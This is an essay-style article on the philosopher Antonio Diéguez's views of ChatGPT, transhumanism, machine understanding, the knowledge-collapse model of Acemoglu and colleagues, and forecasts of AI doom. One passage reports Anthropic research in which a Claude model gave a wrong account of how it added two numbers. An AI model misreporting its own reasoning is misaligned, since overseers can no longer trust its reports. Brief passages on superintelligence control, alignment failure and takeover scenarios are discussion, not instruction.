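# Antonio Diéguez on ChatGPT and generative AI

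## Who Diéguez is and where he has written about AI

Antonio Diéguez Lucena is a Spanish philosopher of science who holds a chair of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Málaga. He is best known for criticizing transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology and, for many adherents, to create a posthuman successor. He also comments on generative AI, systems trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images or other content. The most familiar of these is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, which is trained to predict the next piece of a text and usually trained further to answer requests.

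### From scientific realism to technology

Diéguez finished his doctorate at Málaga in 1987, stayed to teach, and became a full professor in 2010. His first long-term research subject was scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true, even where they describe things nobody can observe. In his *Curriculum Vitae Abreviado (CVA)* (Diéguez Lucena, 2025), he calls his realism moderate and close to that of the philosophers Ilkka Niiniluoto and Philip Kitcher. He has published a book on the subject, *Realismo científico* (1998), and about twenty articles and chapters.

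He then enrolled in biology and took three years of courses. Philosophers had tested the arguments for and against realism almost entirely on physics, and he wanted to know how well they held up in biology. He also worked on how cognitive abilities evolved in animals, the subject of his 2011 book *La evolución del conocimiento* ("The evolution of knowledge"). This work probably matters for what he thinks of chatbots, because someone who has spent years studying knowledge as something animals evolved will not start by assuming that it can exist in text alone. In 2015, years before ChatGPT, he also published a chapter on how scientists can gain understanding from models they know to be false.

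Diéguez came to technology through two topics, technological determinism (the thesis that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt) and human enhancement. The second led to *Transhumanismo* (2017) and *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate bodies", 2021). In 2024 he published *Pensar la tecnología* ("Thinking about technology"), a philosophical guide to current technological development. He sat on Spain's national committee for research ethics from April 2023 to April 2025, and since September 2024 he has led a four-year project on existential risks, technology and politics with Manuel Arias Maldonado.

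Some of this work touched on AI but wasn't about chatbots. In 2023, with P. García Barranquero, he published a chapter on superintelligent machines, mind uploading and the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes unpredictable. In July 2024 the magazine of the Spanish Meteorological Association reprinted his essay on responsibility in science, *Ciencia, tecnología y tecnociencia socialmente responsables*. It lists AI among the "technosciences", fields where the same teams develop the theory and patent the products. Diéguez rejects the idea that scientists only look for truth and can leave the consequences to engineers. One of his test cases is a mathematician who improves facial recognition algorithms while knowing that authoritarian governments use them to control their populations. He says it is hard to avoid asking whether that mathematician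 is acting responsibly, but he doesn't answer the question.

### His view of transhumanism

Eva Catalán asked Diéguez in *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* whether transhumanism is a utopia or a dystopia. He said dystopia, but credited the movement with a philosophical point. Transhumanists deny that human beings have a fixed essence, a set of necessary and sufficient properties that science must never touch. Diéguez thinks that evolutionary biology and philosophy both make such an essence very doubtful, so he doesn't reject enhancement just because it would alter human nature. He opposes both a free market in modifications and a total ban. He says the criteria for what to allow should be clear but open to revision, because nobody can know the moral ideals of future generations.

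He takes several of the technologies seriously. Researchers have extended life and reversed some ageing in mice, and he would welcome a few more decades of healthy life for people, though he doubts that they would necessarily be happier. He also expects that people will control phones and computers through electrodes placed on the head. Many transhumanists see mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a machine, as the way to immortality, but he says it is science fiction and will remain so.

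That last claim is a strong one, and he gives no argument for it in the interview. Telos' *Inteligencia artificial*, an undated article on whether AI deserves its name, mentions Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers as philosophers who think a computer could replicate neural activity well enough to produce consciousness. If they are right, there is one less obstacle to uploading, but a conscious copy of someone's mind might still be another person. Diéguez has worked on that problem (he lectured on transhumanism, the Singularity and personal identity in San Sebastián in October 2023), but he doesn't bring it up with Catalán.

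Diéguez argues more fully about inequality. He says enhancement technologies will be expensive, so a rich minority would get them first and turn an economic advantage into a biological one. Transhumanists reply that prices will drop, as they did for mobile phones, and that public health systems will then offer enhancements to everyone. Diéguez grants that this could happen, but says the first buyers would already have their lead by then.

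### The texts on generative AI

Telos lists a 2023 podcast episode by Diéguez on AI and philosophy among its references, but this account is based on his later texts, dated November 2025 to August 2026.

The earliest is Catalán's interview, in issue 128 of Telos, the magazine of the Telefónica Foundation (November 2025). The interview was on transhumanism and Diéguez's 2017 book, but about halfway through Catalán asked whether generative AI is useful, and to whom. Diéguez answered with ideas from José Ortega y Gasset, the Spanish philosopher who lectured on technology in 1933. Ortega thought that technology mainly serves needs we could survive without, such as music or books, and that these are the needs that make a life human. He also described a "crisis of desires", in which technical means grow so fast that people no longer know what ends they want. Diéguez thinks AI has put us in that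 position. He calls it very beneficial, especially in health care, but he also complains that companies train models like ChatGPT on copyrighted work and that the authors then lose jobs to them. He holds up the European Union's AI Act as an example to follow. Several of these claims get only a sentence or two, since an interview leaves little room for argument.

The second text, *El apocalipsis*, is an essay for the February 2026 issue of the magazine Letras Libres. In it, Diéguez responds to a series of predictions about the end of humanity, many of them from people who build or fund AI. He starts with the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which its board moved in January 2025 to 89 seconds before midnight, the closest since the clock began in 1947. He distrusts both the predictions and the motives behind them. At the end he says he asked Gemini, Google's chatbot,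 whether Silicon Valley's executives are sincere about the apocalypse. He quotes the reply, calls it good, and says it may have been worth the electricity and water it used.

The most recent article is *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?* ("Will AI transform the human mind in the future?"), which the cultural magazine Jot Down published on 19 August 2026. It was prompted by a working paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, who built a mathematical model in which reliance on AI advice can destroy a community's shared general knowledge. Diéguez is now writing about agentic AI, which he describes as AI that acts for us as well as informing us.

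### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rarer name such as Gasset may split into two or three. If someone types "Ortega y Gasset was born in", the program cuts the phrase into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends the lists through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer updates a token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. At the end, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more.

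A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Here is how that works with invented scores and a vocabulary of only four tokens:

| Possible next token | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madrid | 5.0 | 79% | 96% |
| 1883 | 3.4 | 16% | 4% |
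| Spain | 2.0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Málaga | 1.0 | 1% | 0.03% |

The program then chooses a token, usually by a random draw that follows these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Before softmax is applied, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the top candidate more likely, as the last column shows. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the whole calculation again on "Ortega y Gasset was born in Madrid", where a full stop or the word "in" will score high. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

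Málaga is in the table because Ortega went to school there, so many texts mention him and the city together. With these numbers, the program would choose Málaga about once in seventy tries and produce a fluent but false sentence. The loop has no step that checks the sentence against a register of births.

The scores depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. In the first stage of training, the model gets an enormous amount of real text and has to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For the model in the table, the penalty is 0.24 if the text continues with "Madrid" and 4.2 if it continues with "Málaga". After each batch of text, the training program changes the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

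A model with only this training continues texts, so it may well follow a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore trained the model behind ChatGPT further before releasing it. First, people wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Then people ranked competing answers, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

The largest change since 2023 is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of software, an automatic checker marks them, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to correct results. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely available model to depend heavily on this method. Such models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and they have improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy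 to check. The method also makes it less accurate to describe language models as imitators of human writing, because it rewards attempts that work even if no one has ever written anything like them.

Developers have also connected models to tools. The software around the model treats certain outputs as commands. It runs a web search or a piece of code and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. In the Ortega example, a search would add a biography to that text, and the probability of "Málaga" would normally fall to almost nothing. An agent is a model that repeats this loop many times towards a goal, reading files, running programs and correcting its own errors, while still producing its output one token at a time.

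### What he would call general AI

Diéguez has doubts about the name "artificial intelligence". Telos reports that he would prefer "decision-support systems", because the word "intelligent" invites people to picture machines doing everything a human mind does. He thinks this picture is wrong for now, while AI is still specific rather than general.

The name fits software that scores loan applications or flags suspicious scans for a doctor. It fits ChatGPT less well, because people often ask it to write something when they have no decision to make, and an AI agent may make the decision itself. "Specific" is also an awkward word for a model that translates, drafts contracts and writes code with one set of weights.

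Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. In the Telos interview, Diéguez also uses "superintelligence" for the merger of person and machine that some transhumanists hope for, which would have an intelligence several orders of magnitude above ours.

Diéguez's definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one. In Letras Libres, he wonders whether general AI is even feasible, and specifies that he means an AI able to understand the world at least as well as a human does. Researchers can test whether a system performs as well as people on a given set of tasks, but it is harder to test whether the system understands the world, and the answer depends partly on what understanding is. By his definition, a system could match people on every task researchers gave it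 and still not be a general AI.

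## Whether language models understand, and what they do to human understanding

### What Diéguez has said about machine minds

Diéguez suggested renaming AI "sistemas de ayuda para la toma de decisiones" (systems that help people make decisions). Telos prints the phrase without a reference, and the article's bibliography lists only one work of his, the 2023 podcast episode, so he may have made the suggestion in conversation. He doesn't always use the new name himself, and in Letras Libres he introduces Gemini as Google's artificial intelligence.

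According to Telos, he also thinks that AI would need consciousness to be intelligent, and that today's machines don't understand what they do, even when they solve problems that would take intelligence in a person. His views about the word "intelligence", consciousness and understanding are separate, so he could be right about one and wrong about another. Someone who believes that ChatGPT understands contract law might still object to calling it intelligent, because the word would lead customers to expect common sense as well. Consciousness is a matter of whether a system experiences anything, which a dog presumably does without understanding anything about contracts.

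His reasons for disliking the word "intelligence" can also conflict. According to Telos, he objects to it as long as AI is specific rather than general, so a machine that could do everything a human mind does would remove the objection. But if intelligence requires consciousness, a general AI that experienced nothing still shouldn't be called intelligent.

He makes his flat denials in Telos, but he is more cautious in Letras Libres, where he asks whether an AI could ever understand the world as well as a person does. The question suggests he thinks current systems fall short of that, but it doesn't commit him to saying they understand nothing. He doesn't discuss machine consciousness there.

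Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, also rejects the word. Fontevecchia (2026) reports in *Luciano Floridi* that he sees AI as agency rather than intelligence, because it acts and has effects without understanding anything. Floridi's name suits AI agents better than Diéguez's does, but neither name is evidence about whether AI understands.

### Whether symbols can have meaning for a machine

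Telos compares ChatGPT to the "Chinese room", a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A woman who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. She looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The people outside find her answers sensible, though she doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in her position, because it handles symbols by their form (syntax) and has no access to what they mean (semantics). He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

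Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, apply the distinction to machine learning. They start with an expert system that contains the fact that a dog is an animal and the rule that animals are living beings. When asked for a living being, it returns "dog". A search through stored statements fully explains this answer, so there is no need to assume that the program knows what a dog is. They then show that such rules are a special case of probabilistic models, since "A makes B likely" becomes "if A, then B" once all uncertainty is removed. A universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, could carry out the steps of both kinds of system. They infer that explaining a neural network doesn't require an appeal to meaning either.

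That inference is too quick. A physiologist could describe everything in a person's brain as ions crossing membranes, without mentioning meaning, and the person would still understand things. If a neural network is one kind of computation, it can't do what no computation can do, but some computations might still amount to understanding. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco rule this out by definition. They tie understanding to "intuition", which they define as an immediate grasp of something through an irrational process. No program could meet that condition, however well it performed. They wrote in early 2023, with GPT-3 among their examples, but their argument hardly depends on what GPT-3 could do, so better models don't refute it.

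Searle's critics replied that the woman is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that she could memorize the rulebook and still not know Chinese. Many critics don't trust that intuition, because a rulebook able to handle any question would be far larger than anything a person could memorize.

Others start from the ordinary meaning of "understanding". A teacher who says that a pupil understands fractions means that the pupil can use them in unfamiliar problems, explain them and notice mistakes. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and researchers can look for it in a machine.

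Researchers can also look at how a model gets its answers. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave a Claude model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found internal activity representing Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore identified the state first and used it to find the capital, rather than just repeating a memorized phrase.

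The same researchers found a less flattering case. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. It could add, but its explanation of how it added was wrong. (People also misreport how they reach their answers, so this doesn't show that the model understood nothing about addition.)

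A follower of Searle can accept all of this and still say that the activity for Texas is just another symbol, linked by rules to other symbols but not to Texas itself. Telos reports a related view from the philosopher Carlos Madrid, who holds that reasoning means operating in an environment with a body. Language models have no bodies, but AI agents do operate in a kind of environment. When an agent runs a program and gets an error message, it receives a correction from something other than human writing. Whether that is enough contact with the world is still in dispute.

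Performance has also improved greatly since those early arguments. In July 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, solved the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems are stronger. Only five contestants solved that problem, as Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first translated the problem into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and AlphaProof then found a proof that Lean accepted.

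Telos cites Cristina Aranda's opinion that AI can't find truly innovative solutions because such solutions require sensitivity, emotion and empathy. A proof that all but five contestants missed is hard to reconcile with that opinion, or with Madrid's claim in the same article that AI only remixes and classifies. But passing Lean's check isn't evidence of understanding, because Lean checks only that each line follows from earlier ones by formal rules, and hardly anyone thinks that Lean understands mathematics.

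Finding the proof is different from checking it. Either AlphaProof understood a good deal of algebra, or a system can solve a problem that defeats most of the world's best young mathematicians without understanding it. Someone who ties understanding to ability will accept the first option. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco can accept the second, because they think solving a problem never requires understanding it. So the blanket denial that Telos attributes to Diéguez is hard to defend if understanding is an ability. It is easier to defend if understanding requires conscious experience, but then he needs an argument that the models lack experience, and neither the proof nor the Dallas experiment is evidence for or against that.

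### His essay on knowledge collapse

Diéguez's August 2026 essay in Jot Down is about the understanding of people who use AI. He begins by warning that the paper he is discussing has not been peer reviewed, and he calls its main idea disquieting. He then explains that people usually gain general knowledge by studying particular cases and learning what many of them have in common. An AI that supplies very good solutions to particular problems could break that connection, because people would have less reason to look for the causes behind the problems. He says general knowledge matters most to society and that science is built on it. He quotes the economists for the claim that all human knowledge could end up destroyed.

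Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach that conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* by proving theorems about an idealized community. They don't fit their model to data.

In each period of the model, every member of a new generation estimates two numbers. The general number is the same for the whole community and stands for shared knowledge, such as how a disease works. The personal number stands for the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. An estimate succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth. Getting both numbers right earns the most, while getting only the personal number right earns nothing, just as a doctor who has recorded every symptom can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

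Improving an estimate takes effort. That effort gives a person information about their own case and gives the community a little information about the general number, which later generations inherit. Each contribution is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who tracks down a rare bug. The programmer benefits from fixing it, but an explanation posted on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, mostly helps strangers.

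AI enters the basic model as advice about the personal number only. The quality of any information is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The chance of landing within one unit of the truth is 2Φ(√precision) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose someone starts with a precision of 1 and could add another 1 by studying. The formula gives these values:

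| Precision added by AI | Chance of success without study | Chance with study | Gain from study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68.3% | 84.3% | 16.0 points |
| 3 | 95.4% | 97.5% | 2.0 points |
| 8 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |

People therefore have little reason to study when the advice is good. Acemoglu and colleagues also multiply the gain from studying by the chance of getting the general number right, so people have less reason to study in a community that knows little.

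The community's stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of its estimate of the general number. It changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + c) + d

Here c is what everyone's effort adds, and d is the uncertainty that a changing world adds, for example through new diseases. If d is 0.25 and c is 2, a stock of 2 stays constant, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If AI leads people to contribute half as much, the stock falls to 1.71 in the next period. If contributions stay at that level, it settles at about 1.56, so the community knows less than before, but its knowledge hasn't collapsed.

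### When knowledge collapses

A collapse requires effort to keep falling as the stock falls. How fast effort falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which it changes when the reward for it changes by 1%. In this model, the threshold for collapse is an elasticity of 4.

When the stock of knowledge is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, so half the stock needs a quarter of the effort. The effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves their effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort drops to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

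When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, there is a tipping point. A community keeps a high stock of general knowledge if it starts above this point, but its stock falls towards zero if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a critical accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it began with. Nobody can then use the AI's advice on particular cases, even though the advice is still excellent.

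This trap cannot occur when the elasticity is below 4, though more accurate AI still reduces the stock of knowledge. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes a "sweet spot" of modest accuracy in both cases, beyond which AI makes people worse off. It derives a two-step policy from the model, with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild knowledge and then a permanent cap on accuracy.

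Better sharing of what people learn also helps, but the protection grows slowly. In very large communities, the critical accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge, so squaring that number only doubles the accuracy the community can withstand.

With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort by about a third when the return to study falls by 10%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimate this elasticity, although the collapse depends on it. It probably differs between professions. Medical students have to complete years of training whatever AI can do, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such requirements make effort less elastic.

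Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their basic model fits a world where AI doesn't invent new treatments or discover new diseases. Yet in their introduction they credit AI with helping scientists design new proteins, and such work adds to general knowledge. In an extension of the model, AI generates knowledge without human effort, so some general knowledge survives even a collapse. The Stone Center still expects public knowledge to erode unless AI's contribution is very strong. That contribution probably varies a lot by field.

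There is some evidence that people are contributing less. As Kallel and El Louadi report, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The model predicts this kind of decline. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them. Other studies found that customer-support staff and professional writers worked faster with AI. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism fails if people spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn.

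### What Diéguez adds to the model

In Jot Down, Diéguez says that a loss of general knowledge would also spoil the human-made data that AI needs for training, and that models could become self-referential and lose touch with reality. He attributes this to the economists, who do say in their introduction that AI depends on human knowledge. In their basic model, however, AI's accuracy stays fixed while human knowledge disappears, so the collapse doesn't depend on AI getting worse.

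Diéguez also describes general knowledge as an understanding of causes. In the model it is only how precisely a community can estimate a number. A community that got the number from an oracle, with no idea why it was right, would count as very knowledgeable. So the theorem can't show that people will stop understanding causes, though that seems to be his worry. He has written about how scientists gain understanding from models they know to be false, and this model could still be useful in that way, by describing precisely how good advice might weaken the incentive to learn.

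Whether people actually understand less is an empirical question. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded participants' electrical brain activity as they wrote essays, some with a language model and some without help. Model users showed weaker neural connectivity, and most of them couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence, because the experiment was small and short and neuroscientists disagree about whether lower connectivity means impaired thinking.

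## Whether general AI is near, and who gains from saying so

In Letras Libres, Diéguez replies to people who predict that AI will soon end humanity or that it will save us. He thinks both groups claim knowledge that nobody has, and that both have inherited religious hopes of redemption. He also suspects that their forecasts serve technology companies, which need investors and want to operate without restrictions. He asks whether anyone can build general AI, and whether it matters enough to justify the energy it takes.

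Diéguez held most of these views before ChatGPT. In *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano*, an essay from about 2016, he criticized the engineer Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045. Kurzweil based his predictions on the exponential growth of computing power. Diéguez answered that no physical cause forces this growth to continue, and that faster calculation may not produce intelligence. He accepted that nobody had proved superintelligence impossible, but thought it might be too hard for us ever to build. In *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?*, Diéguez (2019) also rejected Silicon Valley's promise of a paradise on earth, and noted that the people making it had a financial stake in the technologies.

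### Doom, paradise and the middle

Diéguez says that apocalyptic visions and ultra-optimism are both worth very little, because the people who hold them speak too confidently about things nobody knows for certain. His example of an optimist is Marc Andreessen, an American investor who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. He also complains that people who think about the future never say it will be much like the present. He had said so himself in 2019, when he bet that the next ten or twenty years would still bring inequality, wars, fanaticism and the miseries of old age, with AI built into every part of life, and seven years later the bet is holding up well.

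Diéguez is right that nobody knows whether general AI is near, but that doesn't make it unlikely. Uncertainty can be a reason to investigate, as when a doctor who can't tell whether a lump is cancer orders a biopsy. Diéguez also makes forecasts himself. He calls nuclear war and runaway climate change more probable than an AI apocalypse, and he says mind uploading will always be science fiction. If he can judge those chances, other people can try to judge the chance of an AI catastrophe, and he would have to consider their reasons.

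Diéguez told Catalán that extreme views dominate the debate because they frighten or excite people most, and that a moderate critical position is hard to maintain. He wants to keep what is good in AI and control the rest. That is a sensible policy, but the truth about AI need not lie between the two extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their own view, that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. How much AI can speed up its own development is a factual question, and the answer may be at one of the extremes.

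### Bostrom's two books

Diéguez finds it curious that the same person often preaches both doom and paradise, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example. He tells Catalán that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that people could hardly control a superintelligent AI once they had made it, and that it would probably lead to our extinction, while *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a kind of paradise in which AI has solved all our problems.

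These books are consistent with each other because *Superintelligence* is about what happens if alignment fails, that is, if nobody manages to make the AI pursue the aims and values that people intend, while *Deep Utopia* is about what happens if it succeeds. Diéguez mentions this condition to Catalán but leaves it out in Letras Libres, where he describes Bostrom as moving towards Andreessen's optimism after terrifying everyone with the earlier book.

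Diéguez could have taken a better objection from his own essay of about 2016, where he considered Bostrom's proposals for controlling a superintelligence and had the impression that none would work. If so, the condition for paradise will almost certainly not hold, and *Deep Utopia* is a poor guide to what to expect.

He was more worried in that essay than he is now. He thought a superintelligence, if possible, would probably be bad for us, through indifference rather than malice. He praised Bostrom's intellectual honesty about the danger and recommended that researchers build only systems for specific tasks and give up general AI permanently. In 2026 he calls Bostrom's analysis "supuestamente definitivo" (supposedly definitive), but he doesn't say what is wrong with it.

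### Old hopes of redemption

For the religious part of his argument, Diéguez relies on the historian David F. Noble, whose book *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traced the fascination with technology back to Christian hopes of redemption. Noble thought the connection was clearest in the United States, where the people most excited by technology are often the same people who expect Jesus to return. Diéguez sees the same pattern in Silicon Valley's belief that humanity will disappear but a lucky few will upload their minds and join the posthumans.

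Noble's history can explain why people find a forecast attractive before they have much evidence for it, but it can't show that the forecast is false. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's geometrical plan when he studied the planets, and his laws of planetary motion are still taught. The pattern also fits some forecasters better than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American AI researchers, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forecast that hardly anyone would find redemptive.

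Diéguez illustrates the hope that AI will succeed us with a WIRED report on a 2025 party in a San Francisco mansion, where the guests discussed how humanity should end once superintelligence exists. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson proposed building an AI that could learn to do good by itself. It wouldn't save us, but we would leave a morally good successor. Diéguez asks why we should care whether whatever exists after us shares our idea of goodness. One answer is that people do care about what happens after their deaths, which is why they write wills. He also objects that these planners want intelligence to survive but don't much mind whether anything alive, let alone human, survives with it. This objection is harder to answer, and because it concerns what they want, it doesn't depend on whether their forecasts are right.

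### Ord's 1 in 10

Diéguez is scornful of longtermists, who think we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. He reports that one of them, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, considers superintelligent AI the greatest existential risk of this century and puts its probability at 1 in 10. Diéguez calls such calculations "abracadabrantes" (preposterous). He adds that longtermists would want us to take the danger very seriously even if the probability were much lower, because the effects would be so large. He treats this argument as another of their oddities and doesn't answer it.

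The argument is simple arithmetic. The expected number of deaths is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8 billion people alive, and assuming that everyone dies, it gives these figures:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the chance by a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 800,000 |
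| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.8 |

Even at a probability of 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of Ord's estimate, the expected loss is about as many people as live in Valencia. The table leaves out future generations, so Diéguez can't dismiss its figures by rejecting longtermism.

He can't avoid this by saying that nobody knows the probability, either. Suppose he is 99% sure that there is no danger and gives Ord a 1% chance of being right. His overall probability is then 1% of 1 in 10, or 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss is 8 million lives. To reach the bottom row he would have to be almost certain that Ord is wrong, and he objects to that kind of certainty about the future in others.

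One could answer the argument by rejecting the multiplication when probabilities are tiny and have no evidence behind them. Otherwise anyone could demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. This answer works against a made-up chance of 1 in a billion but poorly against 1 in 10,000, since safety regulators routinely act on risks of that size. Strong evidence that nobody can build general AI, or that people could easily control it, would also answer the argument. Diéguez raises the question of feasibility in Letras Libres but offers no evidence there.

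Diéguez's best reply is about what follows from the numbers. A decision should depend on the right-hand column, the cost of the measure, and what else the money could do. If ideas like Ord's draw money away from preventing nuclear war, as Diéguez might fear, we have to do the same calculation for nuclear war and compare the results. Nor is an expected loss of 800 million lives a reason to leave companies alone. To justify that, they must also claim that only they know how to build a safe superintelligence and that regulation would get in their way. Diéguez identifies that claim clearly, and he is right to distrust it, because it is the part of the argument that benefits the companies.

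### Who gains from the warnings

Peter Thiel, who cofounded PayPal and the surveillance and data company Palantir, best fits Diéguez's suspicion. Citing Laura Bullard's article in WIRED, Diéguez reports that Thiel expects an Antichrist who will exploit fear of technology to unite the nations, probably under a world government that controls technology globally. Thiel believes rapid technological progress would help hold this figure back. He also expects the Antichrist to rise to power by talking about Armageddon and offering security. Diéguez enjoys the irony that Thiel is doing the same while Palantir signs contracts worth 10 billion dollars with the Trump administration.

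Yudkowsky fears AI itself, whereas Thiel fears the people who would restrain it. Diéguez says Yudkowsky is famous mainly for asking in 2023 for the closure of the big AI research centres and suggesting that those who resisted be bombed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for Time, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. An Effective Altruism Forum post of the same title reproduces his proposals. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and the shutdown by governments of the computer clusters that carry them out. If a country outside the agreement built a new cluster, he thought governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

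Diéguez's summary of Yudkowsky is recognizable but loose. Yudkowsky wrote about governments attacking a building full of computers if an international agreement failed to stop it, whereas "those who resisted" suggests researchers who refused to leave their laboratories. Diéguez also omits the most alarming passage, where Yudkowsky says that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Even people who shared Yudkowsky's fear objected to that. One commenter on the forum, who put the chance of doom below 20%, thought the plan was insane for anyone with an estimate that low but made sense for someone who put it above 99%.

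The plan is a strange way to attract investors, whatever its merits. A determined sceptic could reply that warnings of extinction make the product look powerful, whoever gives them. But if those warnings count as marketing, and promises that AI will be safe do too, then no statement could count against the sceptic's suspicion.

Gaining from a forecast doesn't make it false either. A company that sells flood insurance gains from predictions of floods, and those predictions can still be right, but its customers should look for a forecaster who isn't selling anything. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) separates people who talk about AI risk for business revenue from those who worry about national security, and Diéguez's argument needs similar distinctions. It also needs updating. He writes that the technology magnates who tell the story of salvation flatly reject any regulation of AI,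 but in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. In a Spanish radio interview about those calls, reported in Portillo's *Un experto en IA explica en Onda Cero el objetivo* (2026), Julio Gonzalo, a professor at the distance-learning university UNED, said there is a race to achieve superintelligence.

Diéguez ends by asking Gemini whether the executives' warnings are sincere. Gemini's reply was that many executives may really be terrified, but that their warnings are also a powerful marketing tool for justifying projects, influencing politics and keeping capital coming in. Diéguez says that he, too, suspects a marketing strategy. Although Gemini is made by Google, its reply isn't independent evidence. Gemini has no access to what executives privately believe. It was trained on an enormous amount of writing, and journalists and academics had been making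 this accusation for years. The reply also leaves open that the executives are sincere. Better evidence would be whether they say the same things in private, and whether they warn more strongly when they need money.

### General AI at the end of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast for AGI, in the usual sense of the term, during 2026. In April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. In October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, as Digg reported in November 2026.

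Hassabis has the interests Diéguez would expect. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised 2.1 billion dollars in May 2026, and he says wrong regulation is worse than none. But he was already running both companies in April, when he gave the longer forecast, so his position alone doesn't explain why he later shortened it.

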